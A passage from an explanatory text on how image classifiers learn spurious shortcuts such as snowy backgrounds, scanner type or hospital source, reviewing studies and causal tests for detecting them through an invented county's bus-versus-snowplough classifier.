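Researchers can avoid editing images by finding real photographs of familiar things in unfamiliar settings. For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) searched the web for phrases such as "ship on grass" and paid crowd workers to record the weather, time of day and place. The collection has about 21,000 pictures in ten classes, including a few that are close to the county's problem.

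A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised 43% to 50% of the cars in sunny, cloudy or partly cloudy weather, but 39% in rain, 26% in fog and only 9% in falling snow. The snow figure is based on only 39 cars, of which the model recognised three or four, but even the upper end of a 95% interval would be below 25%. The rain figure is more reliable because it is based on 92 cars. The collection has only four pictures of planes in falling snow, which is too few to conclude anything.

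These pictures have no seams or painted shadows, but they don't come in matching pairs that differ only in the background. Falling snow also hides part of a car, settles on its roof and lowers the contrast, which would make the car harder to classify even for a classifier that used only its shape. It would help to know how many of the misclassified cars the network labelled as snowploughs, which are an ImageNet class, but Kattakinda and Feizi report only the accuracy.

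The paper gives two different overall figures for ResNet-50. In the main comparison, its accuracy is 23 points lower in uncommon weather than in common weather, but in the appendix the gap is 16 points. For CLIP, which links images and text, the gap is 17 points in both.

Kattakinda and Feizi also used their labels to train a network to recognise weather, which nobody had recorded in ImageNet. They ran it on all 1.28 million training pictures, and it found falling snow in 3,773, or 0.3%. It agreed with people only 71% of the time, so a count this small could be far off. But the approach would suit the county, which could label the ground in a few hundred photographs and train a network to fill in the rest of the missing column.

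### Rendered, generated and rewritten scenes

A computer-generated scene gives more control than a photograph. The county could place a 3D model of a bus in a street and render it with and without snow, keeping the bus, camera and light the same. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a general tool for such tests, *3DB*, and reported that their findings from rendered scenes carried over to physical objects. Sielemann and colleagues used the same kind of control for their traffic signs. However, someone still has to build the scenes and think of putting snow in them, and a classifier may respond differently to rendered pictures than to photographs.

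An image generator can make the scenes instead. *Spawrious* contains about 152,000 generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, one of which is snow. In one of its six versions, 97% of the Labrador pictures in one training set and 87% in the other show snow. In the test set, every dachshund is in snow, and the other three breeds also have backgrounds they never had in training.

With ordinary training, ResNet-50 got 71.3% of these test pictures right, although the networks reached 98% to 99% on pictures with the same mix of backgrounds as in training. The most common mistake in this version was calling a dachshund a Labrador, which is what dependence on snow would produce. ResNet-50's lowest accuracy across the six versions was 53.1%, in the one that pairs two breeds with two backgrounds in training and reverses the pairing for testing.

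The generator sometimes left out part of what it was told to draw, so a program kept only the pictures whose automatic captions contained certain words, such as "dog". A picture with that word in its caption may still show the wrong breed, and the generator may also draw a Labrador a little differently in snow than in a desert. The larger limitation for the county is that *Spawrious* can show that a training procedure tends to produce classifiers that depend on snow, but not whether the county's existing classifier does.

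Language-guided edits can test an existing classifier on altered versions of its own test pictures. In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite the caption of each photograph and an image editor alter the photograph to match. "A bus on a road" might become "a bus on a snowy road". The language model can generate changes that nobody at the county has thought of, including changes of weather. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) also used text prompts, but to change the background around an object. However, the editor determines what a snowy road looks like, and it may redraw more of the picture than the new words require.

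### Pictures that change the classifier's mind

In all these tests, someone or something has to propose the background. A program can also start from the classifier and look for a small change to the picture that would alter the answer. The result is a counterfactual image, and the usual method is to search for a new picture x̃ that minimises something like

−ln p(target class | x̃) + λ × distance(x, x̃).

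The first term rewards a change in the classifier's answer, and the second keeps x̃ close to the original picture x. Minimising this objective directly often produces noise that changes the answer but is too faint for a person to see. The newer methods therefore use a generative model to keep the picture realistic.

Suppose the classifier in the invented county that weighed snow and shape correctly is given a photograph of a bus on bare ground, and the bus's shape looks like a bus. Making the shape look like a snowplough's would raise the probability of "snowplough" to only 32%, while adding snow and leaving the bus unchanged would raise it to 68%. Every counterfactual version of this photograph that the classifier labels "snowplough" must therefore contain snow, so someone who had never thought of snow would see it appear in the image.

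Looking through a thousand such pictures one by one is tedious. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari ran the counterfactuals for one classifier through other classifiers and checked which outputs also changed. If the county had a snow detector, its score would rise together with the score for "snowplough". This method gives a number instead of a viewer's impression, but it only works for properties that already have a detector.

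Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the repair method that needed no group labels in Delzer and Bender's comparison, puts the same pictures to further use. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a loop:

1. Take a training picture and generate a counterfactual that changes the classifier's answer.
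2. Ask a teacher, who may be a person, whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it has, give the new picture the new label. If it hasn't, keep the old label.
4. Add the picture to the training data and retrain the classifier.

For the county, step 3 would add the missing pictures of buses in snow, labeled "bus". The teacher has to know what a bus is but doesn't have to suspect that the snow is misleading the classifier. The loop still worked on two of the datasets when they contained no exceptions.

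Comparing counterfactuals from before and after the repair also shows whether the classifier's rule has changed. On faces where a watermark was correlated with smiling, the counterfactuals altered the watermark before the repair and the smile afterward. On pictures of ovarian follicles, whose class is defined by the cells inside them, the counterfactuals changed the follicle's size before the repair and those cells afterward.

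However, accuracy after a repair depends heavily on the generator. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, over the four groups after a repair with each of four generators.

| Generator | Camelyon17 | Smiling | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 55.3 | 51.4 | 51.1 |
| SCE | 78.7 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| ACE | 55.3 | 79.4 | 51.1 |
| FastDiME | 50.8 | 60.6 | 88.1 |
| DiME | 48.4 | 62.1 | 51.1 |

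ACE did almost as well as the best generator when the confounder was a small watermark, but it failed completely when the confounder was the brightness of the whole background. Bender and colleagues say that earlier generators tend to favour features that cover few pixels. Snow covers many pixels, so the county could get counterfactuals that add an orange light or part of a blade and wrongly conclude that the ground doesn't matter.

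The teacher was usually a second network, as in Delzer and Bender's comparison. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but only in a test with plain grey squares. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the gain comes from the teacher's judgement and not just from more pictures.

### When an edit changes more than the background

The 54-point difference measures the effect of snow only if the two edits differ only in snow. A generative editor makes this hard to guarantee because, like the classifier, it learned from photographs in which snow often appears with certain objects. When asked to add snow to a road, it might also make a bumper look like a snowplow blade. It might also dim the light, which a classifier can use as a cue by itself.

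Snow added to the vehicle can also distort the result. If the editor covers the wheels and windows of the bus, the picture contains less evidence of a bus, so even a classifier that doesn't rely on snow should become less certain. The county's classifier gives a bus in snow a 68% probability of being a plough when its shape is visible, and 95% when it is hidden. An edit that covered the bus completely would add that entire difference to the apparent effect of the ground. A gravel edit would not correct for this unless it hid just as much of the bus.

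Copying the vehicle's original pixels back into the edited picture partly solves this problem. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) similarly pairs the two kinds of swapped picture in ImageNet-9, keeping a pair only if both pictures contain the same object in the same position. It then repeats the comparison with a neutral background, in case the result depended on one particular replacement. The county could also show the edited buses to people who don't know the purpose of the test, and discard any photograph for which either edit no longer looks like a bus to them.

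According to *Corner Cases*, a study with synthetic ImageNet pictures, an object's size and position can affect how much a network relies on the background. A test on large buses in the middle of the frame might therefore miss a dependence on the background that appears with small buses at the edge, which a roadside camera would often record.

### Retraining and repeating the test

If a classifier makes mistakes because it relies on the background, training it on pictures whose backgrounds are unrelated to the class should remove those mistakes. Roder and Schweighofer fixed their vehicle classifier with AutoBackSwap, which makes such pictures automatically in three steps. A small network finds the object, an image generator fills the hole left in the background, and a program pastes each object onto backgrounds from other pictures. The program also shifts, rotates and resizes the objects.

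For Waterbirds, one person marked the birds in 287 pictures on a coarse 16-by-16 grid, which took just over four hours. Nobody had to record which backgrounds showed water. When the training set had no birds on the wrong background, AutoBackSwap classified 92.2% of its worst group correctly, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. The next-best method reached 79.1%, even though it was given exact outlines of all the birds.

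The realism of the backgrounds hardly mattered. Filling each hole with scrambled pixels or the picture's average colour, instead of the generator's output, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Cutting out the bird accurately mattered much more. Accuracy fell only slightly when the mask included too much background but fell sharply when the mask missed part of the bird, presumably because pieces of the bird stayed in the background.

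The gains were smaller on *Spawrious*. In the version with dachshunds in snow, worst-group accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.4%, and in the easiest version it didn't rise (89.1% before, 88.9% after). Roder and Schweighofer also used worst-group accuracy on validation pictures to tune every method's settings, which the county couldn't do without a record of the snow. The method also doesn't remove cues on the object itself. If most ploughs have snow on their bonnets, that snow stays in the picture when the background changes, and the classifier can keep using it.

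After retraining, the county should run the snow test again. Suppose the classifier now labels 11 of 100 buses as snowploughs when the background is snow and 7 when it is gravel. The effect has fallen from 54 percentage points to 4, which is small enough to be chance. This supports the diagnosis, but the new test should use different photographs and preferably a different editor, because the classifier may have learned to ignore pasted backgrounds. Testing it on the photographs of real buses in snow is a better check. If it still gets those wrong, either painted snow didn't affect the classifier the way real snow does, or something else about those buses was misleading it.

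Xiao and colleagues repeated their tests after training a network on objects with random backgrounds. Its accuracy was 17.3 points higher than before on test pictures with random backgrounds, and 22.3 points higher when the background always came from a particular wrong class. On pictures with no object, it scored about 15%, close to guessing. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with the same objects and different backgrounds. These results are strong evidence that the backgrounds caused the earlier mistakes. The network also lost some accuracy on the unaltered photographs, because it no longer used the helpful context in them.

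### How much do recent models depend on the background?

Recent tests suggest that large models still depend on the background, even though they have trained on far more varied pictures than the county's 1,000. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. One difficulty is choosing the backgrounds, because there are far too many to try, as Liao and Chen (2025) point out in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*.

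Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, dealt with this by ranking backgrounds by their distance from the object. A classifier's final layer has a list of weights for each class, and they took the distance between two classes as

1 − cos(angle between the two lists of weights),

averaged over ten networks after putting them on the same scale. They then pasted ImageNet objects on to 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object, and tested 35 models.

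Accuracy fell steadily with distance for every model, by about 9 to 19 points between the nearest backgrounds and the farthest. The images at both distances were made by pasting, so most of the damage from editing should cancel out, as in the comparison by Xiao and colleagues. The decline also remained after adjusting for the object's position and size and for visible edges. CLIP's accuracy fell in the same way, so learning from captions as well as pictures had not removed its dependence on the background.

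The distance comes from classifiers, so the reasoning may be circular. Bersch and colleagues found the same decline in accuracy with distances based on networks that had learned without class labels, but not with distances based on CLIP's text or on a dictionary of word meanings. "Far" therefore means far apart as measured by an image classifier, and a person might order the same backgrounds differently. On some backgrounds, mostly of human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance. Natural scenes caused most of the interference, and snowy roads have elements of both kinds of background.

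A Vision Transformer divides a picture into patches. In one such network, many patches sometimes identified the object correctly even though the final answer was wrong. A simple correction that used the patches recovered up to 5.7 points of accuracy, but Bersch and colleagues measured this on the same pictures they had used to develop it. Most of the decline in accuracy came from pictures in which few patches identified the object, so the correction can't solve the whole problem.

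Roder and Schweighofer tested three large models without training them on the task: CLIP, SAM 3 (which outlines whatever object a user names) and Qwen3-VL (which answers questions about pictures). The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. The *Spawrious* column is for the version with dachshunds in snow.

| Model | Waterbirds | *Spawrious* |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.0% / 31.5% | 91.9% / 79.6% |
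| SAM 3 | 64.1% / 38.0% | 79.3% / 59.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 86.5% / 70.6% | 86.8% / 73.4% |

CLIP does very well on one test and badly on the other. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that its training data contain a great many dogs and no strong link between these breeds and these backgrounds. The class names may also contribute to the bad result, because CLIP matches pictures to words, and a picture of a lake fits the word "waterbird" quite well whatever bird is in it. A classifier that chose between "bus" and "snowplough" in the same way could match a snowy road to "snowplough" whatever vehicle is on it.

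Qwen3-VL was told to ignore the background, and it did significantly worse without that instruction. This is encouraging for the county, since someone could give the same instruction without suspecting that water or snow matters. Even with the instruction, the model misclassified almost 30% of the images in its worst group. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest multimodal models of late 2026.

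Pretraining on pictures from the same field also helps only partly. Bender and colleagues used UNI, a large model for microscope images of tissue, on Camelyon17 pictures in which the hospital nearly always indicated the diagnosis. With a new final layer, UNI averaged 70.6% over the four groups, compared with 55.3% for a small network trained from scratch. Fine-tuning the rest of UNI on the same skewed pictures lowered its average to 67.9%.

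## What if the variable leaves no mark that people can see?

Someone has to know that snow is the cue before they can replace it in a photograph. Nobody can deliberately replace a cue they can't see, such as the slight blur in the bus company's pictures. The explanation methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested also mostly failed to reveal the blur that the researchers had planted.

The best-documented cases of classifiers using cues that people missed come from medicine, partly because hospitals tend to record who took each image, where, and with what equipment.

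### Pneumonia and the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in the Indiana University network. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, and its pneumonia labels also included cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

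They trained one network on pictures from both Mount Sinai and the NIH and measured its AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random picture with the disease higher than a random picture without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

| Test pictures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
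| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

A rule that used only the hospital a picture came from, and not the picture itself, reached 0.861 on the first row. The network could easily have learned something like this rule, since a second network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the pictures from both hospitals. The second network could use the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the frame, but it didn't need them. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

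The network scored 0.815 in Indiana, which is higher than its score within either of the hospitals it trained on. So the 0.931 is misleading, and the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't show that the network failed to cope with a new hospital.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed only the link between hospital and disease. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new pictures from the two hospitals and 0.732 on pictures from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new pictures from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The rise at the two hospitals is far too large to be chance. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

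Training at a single hospital would not have avoided the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans made on the wards from those made in the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 scans. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's scans with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only afterwards, when they looked through the scans by hand.

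### Hip fractures and the scanner

In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues ran 23,557 hip X-rays through a network trained on everyday photographs, then fitted simple classifiers to the features it produced. These classifiers identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

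To find out where the 0.78 came from, the researchers kept the same 207 fractures in the test set and changed which healthy hips they used for comparison.

| Healthy hips chosen | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| To match on age and sex | 0.76 |
| To match on all patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| To match on patient and hospital variables, including the scanner | 0.52 |

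(The last figure is 0.52 in the paper's abstract and 0.53 in its results table.) When the healthy patients resembled the injured ones and had been scanned on similar machines, the classifier did about as well as chance.

Matching may have made the test unfairly hard, for instance by selecting elderly patients whose bones look abnormal anyway. Badgeley and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the matching with a network that Gale and colleagues had built to detect hip fractures, using X-rays from Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although there were fewer variables to match on. Still, a network can evidently recognise a broken hip from the hip itself, which the first classifier hadn't learned to do.

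The county could do the same with its vehicles by comparing each plough with a bus from the same month, road and camera. It would need records of all three.

### COVID-19 and the source of the picture

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections correlated perfectly with the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier using 408 positive X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. It did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

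They had expected classifiers trained on the Valencian pictures to do better on pictures from elsewhere, since both classes came from one region. But these classifiers also did well on pictures from their own dataset and badly on others. The negative pictures came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, over different years, and these differences were apparently enough to mislead the classifiers.

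People could see some of the cues once heat maps had highlighted them. DeGrave and colleagues took one positive and one negative X-ray and swapped the small markers that show which side of the body is which. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative picture and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive picture's score as much, and four raised the negative picture's score more. The effect of the markers was large, but this test used only one pair of pictures.

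*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for cues more like the county's blur. Each of its "detectives" is a classifier that looks for one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If a sharpness detective can separate positive from negative X-rays, sharpness correlates with the diagnosis in that collection. The study found shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, and neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive pictures from Valencia, so a collection can pass both checks and still mislead a classifier when someone combines it with another.

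A detective can check a collection for blur before anyone trains a classifier on it, even if nobody can see the blur. But someone must first think to look for blur and build the detective. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a broader check that summarises a collection and picks out pictures for a person to review.

### Recovering the season afterwards

A county that never recorded snow may still have records that correlate with it. Image files often contain a date, the bus company knows which routes ran when, and a maintenance log may list which camera hung over which road. Such a record is a proxy, a variable used in place of the one nobody measured.

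Suppose the county recovers the dates of 240 new photographs of buses and counts its classifier's mistakes. The numbers are invented.

| | Called "snowplough" | Called "bus" | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 12 | 48 | 60 | 20% |
| Other months | 2 | 178 | 180 | 1.1% |

If the season made no difference, the 14 mistakes would be spread at random over the 240 pictures, and the chance of 12 or more landing on winter pictures would be about 1 in 700,000.

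The table contains only buses because even a perfect classifier's answers can depend on the season when the pictures include more than one class. If the county also had 180 photographs of ploughs from winter and 60 from other months, a perfect classifier would answer "snowplough" for 75% of the winter pictures and 25% of the others, because ploughs are out in winter. Its answers would depend on the season overall, but not among the buses or among the ploughs. The test should therefore check whether the predictions still depend on the proxy when the true class is held fixed.

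A higher error rate in winter only suggests that snow is the cause, because dirt, headlights or a low sun could also explain the 12 mistakes. The county should next check the 60 winter pictures for snow. If 20 of them contained snow and all 12 mistakes were among those 20, snow would be a much more likely cause than headlights. The error rate in snow would also be 60%, three times the rate for winter as a whole. A proxy that only roughly follows the real variable dilutes its effect, and a weak enough proxy could hide it completely.

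For a cue that nobody can see, looking at the pictures won't help, but the county can still run an experiment. If the mistakes go with one camera, someone can photograph the same buses on the same day with both cameras and compare the answers. (It should expect some false leads on the way. Checking 20 irrelevant records at the usual 5% threshold produces one false alarm on average.)

### Does the classifier use this feature?

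In *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2019) turned the same comparison into a general test. It relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are statistically dependent, one causes the other or a third thing causes both.

Let X be a feature of the picture, such as the size of the vehicle, P the classifier's prediction and Y the true class. If X and P are dependent, the prediction can't have caused the feature, because the picture existed first. The true class could have caused both, as when ploughs are large and the classifier recognises them by their blades. Holding Y fixed rules this out, so if X and P are still dependent, the only explanation left is that the feature affects the prediction.

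A follow-up, *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), tries this on pictures of a box or a cross. Seven small patterns occur in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to tell the two apart. The researchers built a network that could detect only one of the patterns, then tested all seven. Each pattern predicted at least 97.8% of the variation in the network's output, so correlation could not identify the one the network used. With the class held fixed, only that pattern remained dependent on the output.

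The test needs no access to the classifier's inner workings, and it also works for features that aren't regions of the picture. On COCO photographs, the researchers found that an object's vertical position, which a heat map can't highlight, mattered to one classifier for 51 of 80 classes.

Negative results are harder to interpret. For a classifier of two kinds of sparrow, the test found no dependence on the size or colour of the yellow patches by the eye or the white throat, the marks birdwatchers use. The researchers conclude that these features are not relevant to the classifier, but with only 120 pictures, the test may have missed a modest effect.

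The more serious problem for the county is that Reimers and colleagues explicitly assume in the 2019 paper that only the true class affects both the feature and the rest of the picture. An unmeasured confounder violates this assumption. Suppose somebody tests whether the rule that uses only snow relies on headlights. Of the county's 500 buses, 25 are in snow, and say 20 of those have their headlights on, compared with 95 of the other 475.

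| Buses | Total | Called "snowplough" |
|---|---|---|
| Headlights on | 115 | 20 (17%) |
| Headlights off | 385 | 5 (1.3%) |

All the pictures show buses, and the predictions clearly vary with the headlights, so the test would wrongly indicate that the classifier uses them. The variation comes from the snow, but it is attributed to the headlights because they are the only feature in the test.

### Causal graphs with room for missing causes

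Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, drop that assumption. They take a list of readable features for each picture, add the classifier's prediction, and run an established algorithm called FCI that infers a causal graph from which variables are independent of which others. FCI allows for causes that nobody has recorded. The only thing they tell it in advance is that a prediction can't cause a feature of the picture. It then draws one of these connections, or none, between each feature and the prediction:

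| Connection | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → prediction | The feature affects the prediction |
| Feature ↔ prediction | Something unrecorded affects both |
| Feature o→ prediction | Either of these, or both |

Sani and colleagues use a simulation to illustrate how data can reveal a variable nobody recorded. The simulated pictures contain vertical bars, horizontal bars, circles and rectangles, and the correct label depends only on the vertical bars and circles. Circles and horizontal bars both make rectangles more likely. The researchers trained a network on 5,000 of these pictures, then left circles off the list of features.

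Rectangles are correlated with the network's predictions because both are correlated with circles. Horizontal bars also make rectangles more likely, so if rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars should be associated with it even after accounting for vertical bars. The data show no such association. FCI therefore correctly linked rectangles to the prediction through an unrecorded variable and kept vertical bars as a possible cause.

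In the county, the hour of the day could serve the same purpose as the horizontal bars, because drivers turn on their headlights when it's dark. If headlights affected the classifier, it should mislabel buses more often at night. If it doesn't, the association between headlights and mistakes must come from something that isn't on the list. The county would then know to keep looking, which it couldn't learn from any of the other tests here, though the graph wouldn't show that the missing variable was snow.

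FCI may also be unable to settle the question. If the list has nothing like the horizontal bars, it can draw only the third kind of connection. Even a definite arrow depends on having enough data and on no two effects happening to cancel out, and there is usually no right answer to check it against. Sani and colleagues propose realistic edited pictures as one way to check it.

The researchers' test on real X-rays also has a weakness. Their graphs marked three lung findings, including fluid and collapsed tissue, as likely causes of a pneumonia classifier's predictions, which the researchers found reassuring. But they had chosen the 119 healthy X-rays because the radiologist reported no findings in them. Any finding therefore marked an X-ray as one of the 120 pneumonia cases, so the findings would have been associated with the predictions even if the classifier had used some other difference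 between the two sets.

### Two tests for a confounder that somebody has recorded

If the county has recovered a season for every test picture, it can use the partial confounder test from Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*. The null hypothesis, in the usual notation, is

ŷ ⊥ c | y,

which means that the predictions ŷ are independent of the confounder c once the true value y is held fixed. The test works in four steps:

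1. Estimate how the confounder depends on the true value, for example how often ploughs and buses appear in winter.
2. Shuffle the recorded seasons many times, favouring orders that preserve this relationship.
3. After each shuffle, measure how well the seasons line up with the predictions.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles in which they line up at least as well as the real seasons do.

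For two classes, this is close to shuffling the dates among the bus pictures and, separately, among the plough pictures. The method is more useful when the confounder or the true value is a number, such as a patient's age, because there may be no two patients with the same value to compare. It needs the true value, the prediction and the suspected confounder for each test picture, but no retraining. It works only if step 1 is roughly right. Spisak cites a proof that no test of this kind can work for every possible distribution.

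In models trained on the brain scans of 1,865 people, the test found previously unreported confounders, and in several cases it still found bias after standard corrections.

The companion full confounder test checks whether the predictions still depend on the true value when the confounder is held fixed. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* used both tests on scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. A small p-value in the partial test is a warning that the predictions depend partly on the confounder. In the full test, a small p-value is reassuring because it indicates that the confounder doesn't fully explain the predictions.

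The "true value" in these tests is the label someone recorded, which may be wrong. If the classifier called some of the bladeless ploughs that the clerk had labelled as buses "snowplough", its predictions for pictures labelled "bus" would depend on which clerk labelled them, and the test would raise an alarm. The classifier would be right about those ploughs, but the alarm would still help the county trace the labelling errors to the clerk.

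Shortcut testing checks whether making a network encode more about an attribute makes its mistakes more uneven across that attribute. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) added a second task, predicting the patient's age, to a network that detects fluid around the lungs. They varied how strongly training rewarded or penalised success at this second task, which made the network encode more or less about age. They trained 125 versions for each dataset and measured how much each version's error rates varied with age.

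| Training data | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 |
| Sick patients about 11 years older than healthy ones | −0.67 |
| Ages balanced | +0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that networks that encoded less information about age were fairer, and Brown and colleagues take this as the sign of a shortcut. Their method found a strong shortcut where they had introduced one and none where they had removed the link.

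A simpler approach is to check whether a classifier's internal features reveal the confounder, but finding the season in the county's classifier would not mean that the classifier used it. In the experiment, among networks that encoded age about equally well, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the skewed data. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, also notes that attributes like age can often be recovered from a network's features.

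Brown and colleagues studied a skin classifier that was much worse at detecting acne in older patients. The correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), and they concluded that a shortcut didn't seem to be the cause. But −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original lung data, so the acne result is better read as undecided.

Shortcut testing requires a record of the attribute for both the training and test pictures, and the ability to retrain the network dozens of times. A county that bought its classifier could run Spisak's test but not shortcut testing.

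### Pictures from somewhere else

All of these tests need a suspected variable or at least a list of features, but testing the classifier on pictures from a new site needs neither. If the county borrows labelled photographs from a neighbour with different cameras, roads and weather, any shortcut that depends on those things may fail there, even if nobody ever identifies it.

A drop in accuracy still needs explaining, because the neighbour may have different buses, worse cameras or a clerk who labels ploughs differently. Performance can also differ between datasets from the same place. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from the same institution, collected over overlapping periods, and its AUC was 0.76 on one and 0.67 on the other. DeGrave and colleagues checked some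 other explanations for the drop they found. It persisted when they used simpler models, and when they counted patients as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of the disease on their X-rays.

If a classifier's score doesn't drop at a new hospital, that is weaker evidence against a shortcut than it looks, because the same shortcut may work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that their classifiers relied on how the patient was positioned, and that positioning differed between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays in both of their datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a classifier that used either would keep its score wherever that feature was correlated with the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their classifiers' performance, even though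 half of that performance remained at new hospitals.

It matters which neighbour the county asks for photos. The snow rule would score 95% again on photos from another mountain county that photographs its ploughs in January and its buses in June. Photos from a ski resort that runs buses all winter, or from a depot that photographs its ploughs in summer, would be much more informative. Since nobody at the county suspects snow, the best it can do is borrow photos from several places that differ in as many ways as possible, each with enough buses and ploughs for a meaningful test.
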